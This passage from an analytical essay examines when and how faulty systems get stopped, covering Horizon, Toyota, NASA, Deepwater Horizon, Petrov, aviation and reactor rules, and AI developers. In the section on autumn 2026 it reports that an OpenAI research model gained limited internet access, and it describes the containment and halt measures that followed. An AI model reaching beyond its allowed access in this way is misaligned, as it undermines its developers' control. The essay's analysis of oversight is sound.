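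The presumption is also a poor guide because a court needs to know how often a shortfall like the one in front of it turns out to be an error, and a system's general reliability doesn't settle that. Suppose, with an invented error rate, that 17,000 branches each balance their accounts once a month and that Horizon creates a false shortfall in one of every 10,000 balances. Almost anybody would call such a system robust, but its 204,000 balances a year would include about 20 false shortfalls, or nearly 290 over the 14 years in which the Post Office prosecuted. If dishonest staff caused another 40 shortfalls a year, and nobody made honest mistakes, a third of all shortfalls would be false.

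Reform has been slow. In January 2025 the ministry asked for evidence and suggested that a new rule might cover material that software generates, such as Horizon's accounts, but not material that a device merely records, such as text messages and photographs. In February 2026 Shami Chakrabarti, a Labour member of the House of Lords, proposed restoring section 69 but withdrew the amendment after a debate (Parallel Parliament, *Victims and Courts Bill Debate*, 2026). The minister, Alison Levitt, accepted that the presumption could be an enormous obstacle for defendants. But she said such a broad amendment would also cover text messages, medical records and police records, and might bring the criminal courts to a standstill (Westminster Brief, *Victims and Courts Bill*).

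Going back to the old rule has also become harder over time, because courts use far more computer evidence than they did in 2000 and the change would disrupt far more trials. Beeban Kidron, who supported the amendment, had already argued that if computer evidence is everywhere, it is all the more important that the law can test it, and both points can be right. Levitt saw a much stronger case for a rule limited to convictions that rest solely or mainly on a computer's output, which would have covered many of the sub-postmasters and excluded ordinary text messages. On 10 March, nearly 14 months after the ministry's request for evidence, the presumption was still in place. Kevan Jones, who sits in the Lords as Lord Beamish, called it an absurdity and asked for changes to the procedural rules of both the criminal and the civil courts, according to Parallel Parliament.

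### Why Horizon is still running

Post Office branches still run on a later version of Horizon, installed in 2017. Williams initially assumed that this version was much more robust than its predecessors, but warned in the first volume that the assumption might no longer be wholly justified. According to Asian Trader's *Post Office paid Fujitsu over £600m despite plans to replace faulty Horizon*, 70% of the sub-postmasters who responded to a 2024 YouGov survey for the inquiry had experienced unexplained discrepancies since 2020.

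That figure shows that most respondents had seen their accounts go wrong and could not tell why, which is a poor result for an accounting system whatever the cause. It isn't an error rate for Horizon. People with problems may have been keener to respond, and any business that handles cash sometimes miscounts it. The survey also covered several years, and a single discrepancy in that time was enough to be counted.

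The Post Office began looking for suppliers to replace Fujitsu in 2012, but a £40 million project with IBM failed in 2016. BBC's *Post Office paid Fujitsu £95m to extend Horizon* reported that in November 2022 the Post Office gave up on moving Horizon from Fujitsu's data centres to Amazon's, at a cost of £31 million, because the system's age and complexity made the move too difficult and expensive. The Post Office was also building its own replacement, New Branch IT, which was due to reach the first branches in 2023. That project grew so late and costly that an assessment labelled it "unachievable", according to Computer Weekly's *What will the Post Office scandal bring in 2026?*, and the Post Office dropped it soon after a new chairman announced a turnaround plan in November 2024.

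Each failure meant another contract with Fujitsu. Asian Trader, citing a BBC investigation, puts the cost of these bridging contracts at more than £600 million since 2012. The latest, for £41 million, runs to 31 March 2027. Post Office's *1 Year Extension of the Horizon Services Agreement* (2025) gives the official reasons. Horizon combines five systems, for financial services, banking, government services, mail and retail, and is written in outdated versions of software languages. No product on the market could do all five jobs without a lot of extra development, and no new supplier could have taken over before the old contract ran out.

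These reasons need some caution because the law allows this kind of extension without a competition only if changing supplier is impractical, so the Post Office had to say that it was. But its three failed attempts to leave suggest that this was true. The notice also shows how small each step can look, because it gives the £41 million as 4.8% of the original contract's value of about £847 million. With all the earlier changes included, the total has reached £2.479 billion, nearly three times what the Post Office first agreed to pay.

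A replacement for Horizon takes years to build, so in any given March the only alternative to paying Fujitsu for another year is to shut the tills. Avoiding that choice depends on deciding to start a replacement early enough and seeing it through, but no contract deadline forces anyone to make that decision. The BBC's *Post Office Horizon IT contract extended for another year* reports that a government spokesperson blamed past under-investment for Horizon's survival.

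Fujitsu's ownership of software rights made Horizon even harder to replace. In May 1999 a Treasury document warned the prime minister, Tony Blair, that Fujitsu's subsidiary ICL would not grant permanent licences for all of the software. If the Post Office ever wanted another supplier, the owner of the rights could demand a costly settlement. Ian Makgill, a procurement specialist, told the BBC that this was why the Post Office had been unable to leave Fujitsu. It can't be the whole explanation, since the Post Office bought some of the rights for £10 million in 2023 and is still running Horizon three years later. By then few people outside Fujitsu knew how the system worked, and owning the code would not give the Post Office that knowledge.

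In 2026 the Post Office chose the consultancy Accenture to take over running Horizon and the American retail-software firm OneView Commerce to help replace it, according to LBC's *Post Office names Fujitsu's replacements to run scandal-hit Horizon system*. By 30 June the Post Office had delayed signing the contract for the new till system three times (Computer Weekly, *Post Office delays signing Horizon replacement for third time*, 2026). OneView Commerce (2026) announced on 24 August that it had signed the contract, worth £141 million before tax, and would introduce the new tills in phases, but it gave no dates for them.

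According to the Arabic news site Alteef, the Post Office's chief technology officer told Computer Weekly that Fujitsu will be gone 8 to 12 months after the two contracts are signed, and that Horizon will be gone by 2030. Counted from late August 2026, that would put Fujitsu's departure between April and August 2027, after its present contract ends. The Post Office had warned in its notice that it might need another 6 to 12 months. Computer Weekly thought at the start of the year that a new system might not be running until 2033.

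The Post Office still uses Horizon because it has no replacement ready, and there is a good case for keeping it running. Many people collect pensions and do their banking at a post office, and a sudden stop would hurt them and the sub-postmasters, who earn their living from the branches. But this never justified treating Horizon's figures as proof of theft. The Post Office could have marked shortfalls as disputed, looked for faults and declined to prosecute sub-postmasters without replacing the software. It eventually changed its practice while keeping Horizon. It says it has brought no Horizon prosecutions since 2015, and one serving sub-postmaster told the BBC that it now more often settles significant disputes in the branch's favour, although the shortfalls continue.

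### Two AI systems with a way back

Commonwealth Bank of Australia still had human staff to fall back on when it reversed job cuts linked to an AI voice bot. In July 2025, after introducing the bot to answer calls, the bank announced that it would cut 45 customer-service jobs. It said the bot had reduced calls by 2,000 a week. The Finance Sector Union said calls were rising, and that managers were offering overtime and having team leaders answer the phones. The union took the dispute to the national workplace tribunal. On 21 August the bank apologised, said its assessment had not considered everything it should have, and let the 45 choose between staying, moving to another job in the bank and leaving.

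The bank reversed its decision within weeks, while the people were still easy to find and knew the work. Two years later, it would have had to recruit and train replacements. It could also keep the voice bot, but had to stop assuming that the bot could do without the people.

New York City could have withdrawn its faulty chatbot even more easily, but kept it running. The city launched the chatbot on its MyCity website in October 2023 to answer business owners' questions about local rules. In March 2024, the news site The Markup reported that the chatbot had told users that employers could take a share of their workers' tips, shops could refuse cash, and landlords could turn away tenants who paid with housing vouchers, all of which are illegal in the city. The mayor, Eric Adams, kept it online with stronger warnings, arguing that new technology improves through real-world use. It was still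 online in January 2026, when his successor, Zohran Mamdani, said the city would scrap it to save money.

Adams had a point about pilots, since some faults appear only when the public starts asking questions. But the city could have gone on testing the chatbot with its own staff. Business owners already had the city's web pages and telephone helpline, and no other service depended on the chatbot, so C was close to zero. Even a small risk of illegal advice was enough to justify taking it down.

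A missing fallback isn't the only thing that keeps a faulty system running. The most likely difference between the two cases is who the fault affected. If the union was right, the bank's own managers were answering the phones. In New York, the harm would have fallen on a waiter who lost tips or a tenant who lost a flat, and neither would have had reason to suspect a chatbot.

### What a fallback is worth

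Keeping a fallback costs money every year, and in most years nobody uses it. Its value depends on how often a serious fault appears, how long the fault takes to repair, and how much a day's stop would save:

yearly value = (chance of a serious fault per year) × (days to repair it) × (daily saving from being able to stop)

In the earlier example, stopping the system costs £100,000 a day if there is a working fallback. Without one, by year ten, stopping costs £931,000 a day and running with the fault costs an expected £250,000 a day. The operator therefore keeps the system running, and a fallback would save £150,000 a day. If a fault like this has a 5% chance of appearing in any year and takes 200 days to repair, the fallback is worth 0.05 × 200 × £150,000 = £1.5 million a year. If the repair takes ten days, the fallback is worth only £75,000 a year.

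Repair time is easy to underestimate. A firm that expects its supplier to fix any fault within a week can reasonably retire the old system, as happens with much ordinary software. Horizon's owner never had a complete list of the system's faults, so it could not know how long a repair would take.

The same sum shows why operators neglect fallbacks. Suppose the operator bears the whole cost of a stop but only a tenth of the harm. Running with the fault then costs it £25,000 a day, while stopping costs it £100,000 even with a working fallback. It would never use the fallback, so the fallback is worth nothing to it. Everyone else bears the other £225,000 a day, or £2.25 million a year on average, but they don't set the maintenance budget. A regulator or customer who wants a fallback will probably have to require it or pay for it.

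Some fallbacks are cheap. Keeping all 45 of the bank's jobs, at a guessed A$100,000 each, would cost A$4.5 million a year, at a bank that earned about A$10 billion in profit that year. An operator can also send a small share of cases, say one in fifty, to people who do them the old way. This keeps their skills fresh and provides an independent check on the system's results. An operator will pay least for permanent rights to the software, and for regular copies of the records in a format other programs can read, by negotiating them before signing the contract, while the supplier still has competitors.

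An old system kept as a fallback can be faulty too. Computer Weekly reports that some branches did their accounts with a program called Capture before Horizon, and that the body that reviews possible miscarriages of justice is now examining about 30 prosecutions that relied on it. In October 2026 the government announced an independent investigation into pre-Horizon branch software. A sub-postmaster who went back to Capture in 2002 might have swapped one set of false shortfalls for another. Before paying to keep a fallback, an operator should run it on some real work and count the errors, as with the system it may have to replace.

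## Powers and limits that let people inside stop a system

A working fallback is of little use if nobody feels able to switch to it. Organisations have tried to solve this with stop authority and stopping rules. Stop authority is the right of a named person or group to halt the work without a superior's permission. It depends on somebody's judgement when the fault appears, so the pressures that keep objectors quiet also affect it. A stopping rule, written in advance, requires the system to stop or run with restrictions once a specified condition is met. The decision is therefore made before the fault appears, but somebody can usually waive the rule.

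### Toyota's cord

The best-known authority to stop a system belongs to assembly workers at the carmaker Toyota. A worker who notices a problem pulls the andon cord above the line or, in some plants, presses a button. A board lights up to show where the problem is, and a team leader comes to help. Lean Blog (2024) explains that the line stops only if the problem is still there when the time allowed for that job runs out. Even then, buffers between segments let the rest of the line keep moving.

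Workers pull the cord often. Gemba Academy, a training firm, cites a figure of about 5,000 pulls a day for 2,000 vehicles, from a virtual tour of Toyota's Kentucky plant. If each pull had stopped a line for one minute, the plant would have lost 83 hours of production a day. Lean Blog's *Andon Cords at the Toyota Takaota Plant* (2012) reports that during a visit to a Toyota plant in Japan, workers pulled the cords almost constantly but the line stopped only once. The plant had about one team leader for every eight workers, a ratio justified by the stoppages they prevent.

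If a call for help doesn't automatically stop the line, it can be worth making even when a worker doubts there is a defect. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a call takes $1 of a team leader's time and a missed defect costs $200 to fix later. A worker should then call whenever the chance of a defect is above 0.5%. If every call stopped the line at a cost of $100, the worker should wait until the chance was above 50%, and many real defects would get through.

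The cord also makes stopping the default. Once a worker at Toyota pulls it, the line stops if the team leader doesn't come. On the night before Challenger's launch, by contrast, Marshall asked whether anyone disagreed, nobody spoke, and the launch went ahead.

Toyota's workers also have to believe that a false alarm won't count against them. Lean Blog's *What Toyota’s 1992 Booklet Says About Stopping the Line* (2026) argues that this depends largely on how the supervisor behaves in the first ten seconds after a worker pulls the cord. That is plausible, though these accounts come from people who teach or admire Toyota's methods. They are good evidence that workers use the cord, but they can't show how much it contributes to Toyota's quality, because Toyota's plants differ from others in many ways. A car factory is also easy to stop, since nobody is hurt when a half-built car waits for a minute.

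### Stopping work in other industries

Many dangerous industries now have a written policy that anyone may stop unsafe work, but it is hard to find out how often people do. Safety+Health's *Stop-work authority* quotes the oilfield company Baker Hughes, whose employees stopped work on customers' wells 50 times in one year because of risks such as a leak or blowout. The company presented this as a large increase. An outsider can't tell whether 50 is a lot without knowing how many jobs the employees did or how many of the stops were justified.

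Havinga, Bancroft and Rae (2021), in *Deciding to stop work or deciding how work is done?*, have better evidence, because Havinga spent three months inside a water company and rode along with six of its repair crews. The researchers counted a job as stopped if the crew did not finish it as first assigned. Operators who worked alone handed over all or part of almost half their jobs, and crews stopped at least one job on more than half of the days observed. Crews stopped because they had the wrong tools, needed more people, or would have had to cut off a neighbourhood's water at dinner time. They didn't have to justify stopping to anyone, and they didn't think of it as a safety decision.

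The company's safety checklists, by contrast, hardly ever stopped a job. All but one of the crews said that the lists they had filled in that day included something impossible. They carried on because any crew sent in their place would have met the same problem. Havinga saw only one stop that a checklist required, on a job beside a railway, where the crew needed a trained lookout. The operator remembered the requirement and stopped the job without opening the list.

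Crews stopped easily because another crew could take over. When a job was urgent and no other crew was free, they kept going. Havinga and colleagues therefore suggest giving workers other ways to get a job done that they can arrange themselves, instead of more training in how to object. However, their definition of a stop is very broad. It includes handing over a job because the operator lacks a digger, which doesn't involve defying anyone, so the study can't show how readily the same people would stop against a manager's wishes.

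The evidence for assertiveness training is disappointing. Havinga and colleagues note that some airline courses made people more willing to challenge a superior in training exercises, but reviews have not found that the wider programmes containing these courses improve safety. Written policies may still help a little, since workers in focus groups run by Weber, MacGregor, Provan and Rae (2018) said a policy gave them something to point to when they wanted to stop. The researchers also concluded that stopping depends on much more than an individual's willingness.

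### Deepwater Horizon

On 20 April 2010, oil and gas escaped from BP's Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico and ignited on the drilling rig Deepwater Horizon, killing 11 people. BP was in charge of the well, and the contractor Transocean owned the rig. *Macondo Investigation Report Volume 4* (2016), by the CSB, the US agency that investigates chemical accidents, says both companies allowed any employee to stop dangerous work, but nobody used that right in time.

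The Deepwater Horizon crew had a clear chance to stop work a few hours before the explosion, when they tested whether the well was sealed. In a negative pressure test, the crew lowers the pressure in the well and watches whether it rises again, a sign that something is leaking in. According to a presidential commission, the pressure in the drill pipe kept climbing back, eventually to 1,400 pounds per square inch, when it should have stayed at zero. The crew explained this as a harmless "bladder effect" and relied on a second pipe that showed no pressure. BP's own inquiry concluded that BP and Transocean had wrongly accepted the test, according to Safety+Health's *BP releases Deepwater Horizon inspection report*.

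Fear may have kept some people quiet. Bend Bulletin's *Workers on doomed rig voiced concern on safety* (2010) reports that Transocean had surveyed the workers a few weeks earlier, and many were worried about safety and feared reprisals if they reported mistakes. But the CSB points to a failure to recognise hazards. Most frontline workers said they were comfortable identifying hazards, while their supervisors thought the workers missed major ones. One person said of the crew that "they don't know what they don't know." This fits the pressure test better, because someone who believes a well has passed has no reason to stop work, even if it is safe to speak up.

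In 2013 the US offshore regulator began requiring that everyone on a rig have both the authority and the responsibility to halt work that poses an imminent danger. The US Chemical Safety Board (CSB) thinks the rule could backfire, because workers may be criticised for the delay if they stop the job and blamed for an accident if they don't. In Britain and Norway, workers elect safety representatives who have powers but no legal duty to use them. A Norwegian representative can halt work and is not liable for the cost of the stoppage.

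The CSB also objects to the word "imminent". A well has several barriers against a blowout, so losing one rarely puts anyone in immediate danger. By the time danger is imminent, the other barriers have probably failed too. The CSB argues that losing one critical barrier should be reason enough to stop. The argument is persuasive, although it would be hard to attribute any difference in accident rates between countries to this one provision.

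Formal rights can also exclude most of the people doing the work. The 2013 rule requires an operator to consult its own employees about safety. Of the 126 people on Deepwater Horizon, 118 worked for contractors.

### NASA after Columbia

NASA also had a stop authority that didn't work in practice. After the shuttle Columbia broke up in February 2003, officials told investigators that any employee could stop an operation at the first sign of a problem. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003), this "did not reflect reality", and managers sometimes disregarded safety time-outs. While Columbia was in orbit, the engineers assessing the damage from the foam strike asked for pictures of the shuttle, but managers refused. The engineers then had to prove that the shuttle was in danger without the evidence most likely to show it.

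NASA's formal limits had weakened as well. By 2003 it had granted waivers for 3,233 components whose failure could destroy a shuttle and kill its crew. More than 36% of those waivers had not been reviewed in ten years. A waiver is meant to be an exception made after careful thought, but nobody can seriously reconsider thousands of them before each launch.

After Challenger, the Rogers Commission recommended a safety office with direct authority over safety throughout NASA. NASA set up an office in July 1986 but didn't give it that authority, and safety staff still depended for their funding on the programmes they were supposed to check. In 2002 a task force proposed that an independent group hold one of three "keys" needed to certify a launch. The Columbia board thought this proposal was imperfect but agreed that someone independent should be able to stop a launch. Stephen Turcotte, a board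 member quoted by Warwick, said that "the programme should not be deciding its own margins." The board recommended an independent Technical Engineering Authority, responsible for technical requirements and all waivers.

NASA now has three technical authorities, for engineering, safety and health, according to its *Technical Authority FAQs*. They rest on the same idea as naming a safety lead, which made teams of AI agents more careful.

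The new arrangement was tested in June 2006, when NASA's head of safety, Bryan O'Connor, and its chief engineer, Chris Scolese, voted against launching the shuttle Discovery. *Officials tell reporters about 'no-go' shuttle launch votes* (Harwood, 2006) explains that they were worried about foam on the fuel tank's ice-frost ramps, which insulated metal fittings. Engineers had classified the danger as "probable/catastrophic", meaning that the foam would probably cause catastrophic damage at some point in about 100 flights. No shuttle had flown with a risk in that category before. NASA's head, Michael Griffin, decided to launch anyway.

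If "probable" means at least an even chance over 100 flights, the risk was at least 1 − 0.5^(1/100), or about 0.7%, per flight. Over the 17 or so flights that NASA still planned, the chance of catastrophic damage would have been at least 11%. Griffin thought the classification too pessimistic. He also argued that NASA was risking the vehicle and the programme more than the crew, because if foam damaged Discovery, the astronauts could shelter on the space station until another shuttle fetched them. O'Connor and Scolese accepted this argument. Each added a handwritten note to the launch certificate saying that he still opposed launching but did not object to Griffin's decision. However, the rescue shuttle would have had the same ramps, and O'Connor admitted that launching it would be a difficult decision.

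Discovery flew in July and came back safely, which proves very little about the ramps, but the episode is better evidence about how NASA made the decision. According to the Los Angeles Times' *NASA Officials Explain Dissent Over Shuttle Launch*, O'Connor voted no partly to make sure that the decision went to Griffin. In 1986 NASA's top shuttle managers never heard about the argument over the cold. In 2006 the independent officials did not stop the launch, but Griffin, the head of the agency, heard their objections in detail and personally accepted the risk.

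Changing an organisation's structure doesn't necessarily change how its people treat doubts. In June 2024, five thrusters failed on Boeing's Starliner capsule as it carried two astronauts to the space station. The Space Review's *We failed them* describes the independent report that NASA published in February 2026, based partly on 66 interviews. Some interviewees felt that they had to show the capsule was unsafe, when Boeing should have had to show it was safe. One said that arguing an opposing position was like "pushing a rock uphill". Thiokol's engineers and those who worked on Columbia's last flight had faced the same reversal of the burden of proof.

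This time NASA did stop, and it brought Starliner home empty. The astronauts waited for a SpaceX capsule, and their eight-day trip lasted more than eight months. On the way down, another thruster failed and left Starliner with no backup for one direction of control. It landed safely, so the astronauts might have been fine had they been aboard, but one more failure would have killed them. NASA could make this choice because it had a second type of capsule. But the report also attributes some of the risks NASA took with Starliner beforehand to the wish to keep two suppliers.

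### Stanislav Petrov

Sometimes one person without formal authority stops a faulty system from doing harm. Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty in a bunker near Moscow, where Soviet officers monitored satellites designed to detect American missile launches. The system reported a launch, and then four more. Tensions were high that month because a Soviet fighter had shot down a Korean airliner on 1 September, killing 269 people. Petrov's job was to tell his superiors whether the warning was real, and he told them it was false.

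Petrov later gave several reasons for doubting the alarm. He had learned to expect that an American first strike would involve hundreds of missiles, so five made no sense. Ground radar showed nothing. He also knew that the satellite system was new and had gone into service before its makers had fixed all its faults. Investigators later found that the satellites had mistaken sunlight reflecting off high clouds for rocket exhausts.

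Bayes' rule can express Petrov's reasoning. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the chance of an attack on any night was 1 in 10,000, and that the system would detect 95% of real attacks and raise a false alarm one night in 1,000. After an alarm, the chance of a real attack would be 0.000095/(0.000095 + 0.001), or about 9%. If only 1% of real attacks would start with five missiles, but half of all false alarms would look like that, the chance would fall to about 0.2%. Petrov felt much less sure, and said years later that he had thought the odds were about even.

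By Petrov's account, his superiors at first praised him and promised a reward, but then reprimanded him for failing to keep the log while he was dealing with the alarm. He never received the reward, and he thought that honouring him would have forced the army to punish the influential people responsible for the satellites. The army moved him to a less sensitive post and he retired early, though he denied being forced out. Most of this comes from interviews he gave long after the event. His commander, General Yuri Votintsev, confirmed that Petrov had acted correctly.

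It is uncertain whether Petrov prevented a nuclear war, as people often say he did, because his superiors would still have had to decide what to do and might well have waited for the radar. But his treatment set a discouraging example for anyone who might question the system. He was reprimanded over his paperwork even though he was right, while an officer who passed on the false alarm would only have been following procedure.

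### Deciding before the fault appears

NASA was determined to be careful straight after the Columbia accident. Harold Gehman, who chaired the investigation, worried about what would happen a year or 18 months later, once cost and schedule pressures returned. SpaceRef's *Space Station Incident Highlights Need For NASA Reorganization* quotes his argument that NASA should not depend on top managers stepping in to prevent a disaster. Airlines and nuclear power stations deal with this problem by deciding in advance how to handle many equipment faults.

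An airliner can fly safely with some equipment out of order, such as one of two duplicate systems. For each type of aircraft, the regulator approves a master list of what may be broken and on what conditions. Each airline then writes its own minimum equipment list, which can be stricter than the master list but not looser. If a faulty item affects safety and isn't covered, the aircraft stays on the ground. If it is covered, the airline has to repair it by a deadline. In the United States, the deadline is three days for category B items, ten for category C and 120 for category D, not counting the day the fault is found. Each category A item has its own deadline.

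The engineers who write the list don't know which flight a fault will delay. They have no passengers waiting and no monthly target at risk, so they can weigh the danger against the cost more evenly than the manager on duty. The list also protects that manager, who can say the aircraft isn't allowed to fly instead of defending a personal opinion. A captain can still refuse an aircraft that the list permits.

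Regulators let approved airlines extend some of these deadlines. The European rules allow one extension, no longer than the original period, when events outside the airline's control have prevented the repair. An airline short of spare parts has an incentive to see ordinary shortages as events outside its control.

A more serious weakness is that a minimum equipment list can allow a jet to fly without giving mechanics any reason to find the cause of a fault. In Madrid on 20 August 2008, a heater on a Spanair jet's temperature probe was running on the ground, when it should have worked only in flight. Mechanics correctly found that the list allowed the jet to fly without the heater as long as no ice was forecast, and they disconnected it. The pilots then forgot to extend the flaps for take-off, and the alarm that should have warned them didn't sound. The jet crashed and 154 people died. The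 heater and the alarm depended on the same relay, so a single fault may have affected both, though investigators could not establish this for certain.

### Reactors and their deadlines

The operating licences of American nuclear power stations contain similar rules, called limiting conditions for operation. Each condition specifies the minimum equipment that must be working and what the operator must do if it isn't. A station normally has emergency diesel generators to keep the reactor cool if the station loses grid power. Under the regulator's standard conditions, an operator that loses one generator has 72 hours to restore it. An operator that misses that deadline then has six hours to stop the reactor producing power and 36 hours to bring it to a cold shutdown.

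The deadline allows time for repairs before a shutdown because shutting down has its own risks and most repairs are quick. It also limits how much extra risk the operator can take on. If the chance of needing the missing generator is about the same every day, six days without it carry about twice the extra risk of three.

The operator can ask the regulator for more time. In December 2016 a generator at the Palo Verde power station in Arizona broke down badly during a test. The station's licence allowed ten days for the repair, which the Nuclear Regulatory Commission extended to 21 days and then to 62. By the same arithmetic, 62 days carried about six times the risk that the original limit allowed. The operator's extra precautions, such as bringing in portable generators, would have reduced the risk. But the commission made the decision under the kind of pressure that a limit set in advance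 is supposed to avoid. Still, the operator had to make a case for the change, and the commission had to approve it in public. Lawrence Mulloy did not have to make a case or get public approval when he waived the constraint on the shuttle's boosters six times in a row.

It is hard to show how many accidents these rules prevent, because no comparable airline or reactor operates without them. Commercial flying has become extremely safe under minimum equipment lists, but engines, training and air traffic control have also improved. The case for the rules therefore rests mostly on incentives. It is still a strong case, supported by decades of use in aviation and nuclear power, two industries that take safety very seriously.

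### Error budgets

Software companies have adapted the idea to services that change every day. Google's engineers popularised the error budget, which they described in the book *Site Reliability Engineering* (2016). A company first decides how reliable a service has to be. If the target is 99.9% availability over 30 days, the service may fail for 0.1% of that time:

30 × 24 × 60 × 0.001 = 43.2 minutes

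Programmers can release new features as long as some of those minutes remain. Once the minutes are used up, a typical policy freezes all changes except urgent repairs and security fixes until the service is back within its target. A complete outage uses the whole budget in 43.2 minutes. A fault that affects one request in a hundred takes 100 times as long, or 72 hours.

New features cause many failures, so programmers who want to release quickly tend to clash with the colleagues who keep the service running. The budget settles this conflict in advance and gives the programmers a reason to test their work. However, the freeze is only a partial stop, because the existing service keeps running. It also can't help when a system gets worse without anyone changing it, as the hospital models in Kopanitsa's study did.

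The measure is also easy to manipulate. If managers lower the target from 99.9% to 99.5%, the budget rises from 43.2 minutes to 216 minutes. They can also exclude planned maintenance or stop counting slow responses as failures. Each change may be reasonable, because some services don't need to be very reliable. A change is suspicious mainly when it comes just after the budget has run out.

A budget can also miss a fault even when nobody manipulates it. The Anthropic bug that sent requests to the wrong servers in 2025 at first affected 0.8% of requests to one model. If every misrouted request had counted as a failure, a 30-day budget of 0.1% would have run out in less than four days at that rate. But the servers still returned answers, so a budget based on availability would have counted them as successes. For AI systems, the hard part is choosing a measure that this kind of fault would affect.

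Evidence for error budgets comes mainly from the companies that use them. Their accounts show that the method is workable but don't compare similar services with and without a budget.

### Protecting staff who report AI risks

A stopping rule applies only to the faults its writers foresaw. For the rest, an organisation depends on people willing to speak up, and the law can reduce the risk they take in doing so. At OpenAI, departing staff used to risk losing shares they had already earned unless they agreed not to criticise the company. It dropped these terms in 2024 after the news site Vox reported them.

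California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, came into force in January 2026. It bars developers of the most powerful AI models from punishing certain employees for reporting a catastrophic risk or a breach of the act, and from using contracts to prevent such reports. The employees can report to the state's attorney general, to federal authorities, or to someone inside the company with the power to investigate. If an employee shows that a report contributed to their dismissal, the company must show by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also let these employees report anonymously and tell them every month what has happened to the report.

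The monthly updates may matter as much as the ban on retaliation. In the earlier example of an engineer deciding whether to object, a better chance of being heard counted as much as a lower risk of dismissal. Updates make a report harder to forget, although they don't oblige managers to act.

The act has large gaps. It protects only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. A programmer on another team who notices the same danger has to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which mainly covers reports of illegal conduct, and many dangerous decisions about AI break no law. The act also excludes contractors, as the consultation rules on oil rigs did, and it doesn't protect anyone who goes to the press. It defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident,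 so a report about a sycophantic chatbot or an unreliable sepsis alert would usually not qualify. It lets protected employees report a danger but gives them no power to halt the system. The act has been in force for less than a year, too short a time to show whether it has changed what people report.

### What AI developers stopped in autumn 2026

OpenAI was one of two leading AI companies that stopped some of their own work in the autumn of 2026. It paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. According to the company's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, it now trains its frontier models without live internet access and uses its strongest models to look continually for weaknesses in the containment. It has also built a central system that can cut off a job's model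 output within 35 seconds of a halt order.

A fast switch is useful, but the 35 seconds start only when somebody gives the order. A restart at Dhahran would have taken little longer, but nobody told the Patriot crew to do it. OpenAI has also introduced safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough. The company requires a review before a model moves from research to use by staff, and again before its public release. If reviewers insist on the evidence, the burden of proof falls on the people who want to go ahead, which is where Thiokol's Robert Lund said it used to be.

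OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. Reuters reported on 28 September that OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The decision is evidence that OpenAI has kept, at least once, its promise to block releases over problems with behaviour, which it made after the sycophantic GPT-4o update. The company released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, so the decision delayed its release plans by only weeks.

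Anthropic's stop was different because no incident had prompted it. On 30 November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. Smaller-scale research would continue. Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improve. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research into making AI more capable.

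Forecasters at the AI Futures Project, a research group, estimated in December that the six-week training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, or about 5% to 7% of the delay. The estimate comes from a model of how AI research progresses, so it could be far off, but a delay at one company doesn't hold back its competitors. Postponing dangerous capabilities was also only part of what Anthropic said it wanted. If the company uses the six weeks to fix weaknesses in its security, the delay could be worthwhile even if it postpones nothing. Outsiders can judge that only if Anthropic publishes what it fixed.

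All of these decisions delayed new models while customers kept using the existing ones, so stopping was much less disruptive than it would have been after release. That is a good reason to stop at this stage, but it makes the autumn's pauses weak evidence of what either company would do about a serious fault in a model that millions of people rely on. The companies also chose when to pause and resume, and they can change their own rules unless a regulator or a court holds them to their promises.

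## When outsiders demand that an AI system stop

Outsiders who want a company to switch off a system they think is dangerous have to persuade the company, or find a regulator or court that can overrule it. Waymo, a driverless-taxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, faced both kinds of pressure between October 2025 and November 2026. A school district asked it to stop during certain hours, federal regulators investigated it, and California ordered it off the state's freeways. Waymo also issued several recalls and voluntarily paused some services. Because all of this involved one company, its record shows fairly clearly what each action changed.

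### School buses in Austin

American drivers must generally stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out, because children may be crossing. In Atlanta on 22 September 2025, a driverless Waymo stopped for such a bus, then drove around the front of it, close to the children getting off. A television station showed video of the incident. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator, opened an investigation on 17 October (NHTSA, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*, 2025).

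Waymo later explained the cause in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the form manufacturers use to report defects. Its cars are designed not to hold up buses and other priority vehicles. A software release of 20 August, which most of the fleet received in mid-September, changed how the cars predict what other road users will do. After that, a car waiting for a school bus could wrongly calculate that it was in the bus's way and drive on. Waymo's engineers found the fault in October. On 30 October an internal safety committee decided to send out a correction without waiting for the next scheduled release, and all the cars received it between 5 and 17 November.

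The Austin Independent School District has cameras on its buses that film passing cars. In a letter of 20 November, *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066* (2025), its lawyers counted 19 violations by Waymo cars since the start of the school year, or about 1.5 a week. In one, a student was still in the road. Five happened after 5 November, when Waymo wrote to the district that software updates were in place. The district demanded that Waymo keep its cars off the road from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. until it could guarantee that they would obey the law.

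Those five violations show that Waymo's letter was premature, but they don't prove that the correction had failed, because some cars didn't receive it until 17 November.

The district's police chief, Wayne Sneed, said Waymo "did not agree with our risk assessment and respectfully declined to stop operating" (KEYE, *Self-driving Waymo vehicles repeatedly passed stopped school buses, officials say*, 2025). On 24 November, NHTSA's head of defect investigations emailed Waymo to ask whether it had halted its cars as requested or planned to, and whether it would file a recall (Topka, 2025, in *School Bus Follow Up Austin*). Waymo announced a recall on 5 December. It said its recent corrections were sufficient and it would not suspend service (Axios, *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing*, 2025).

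The recall covered 3,067 vehicles. A recall usually means taking the car to a garage, but Waymo owned all of these vehicles and had finished updating them more than three weeks before it filed the report.

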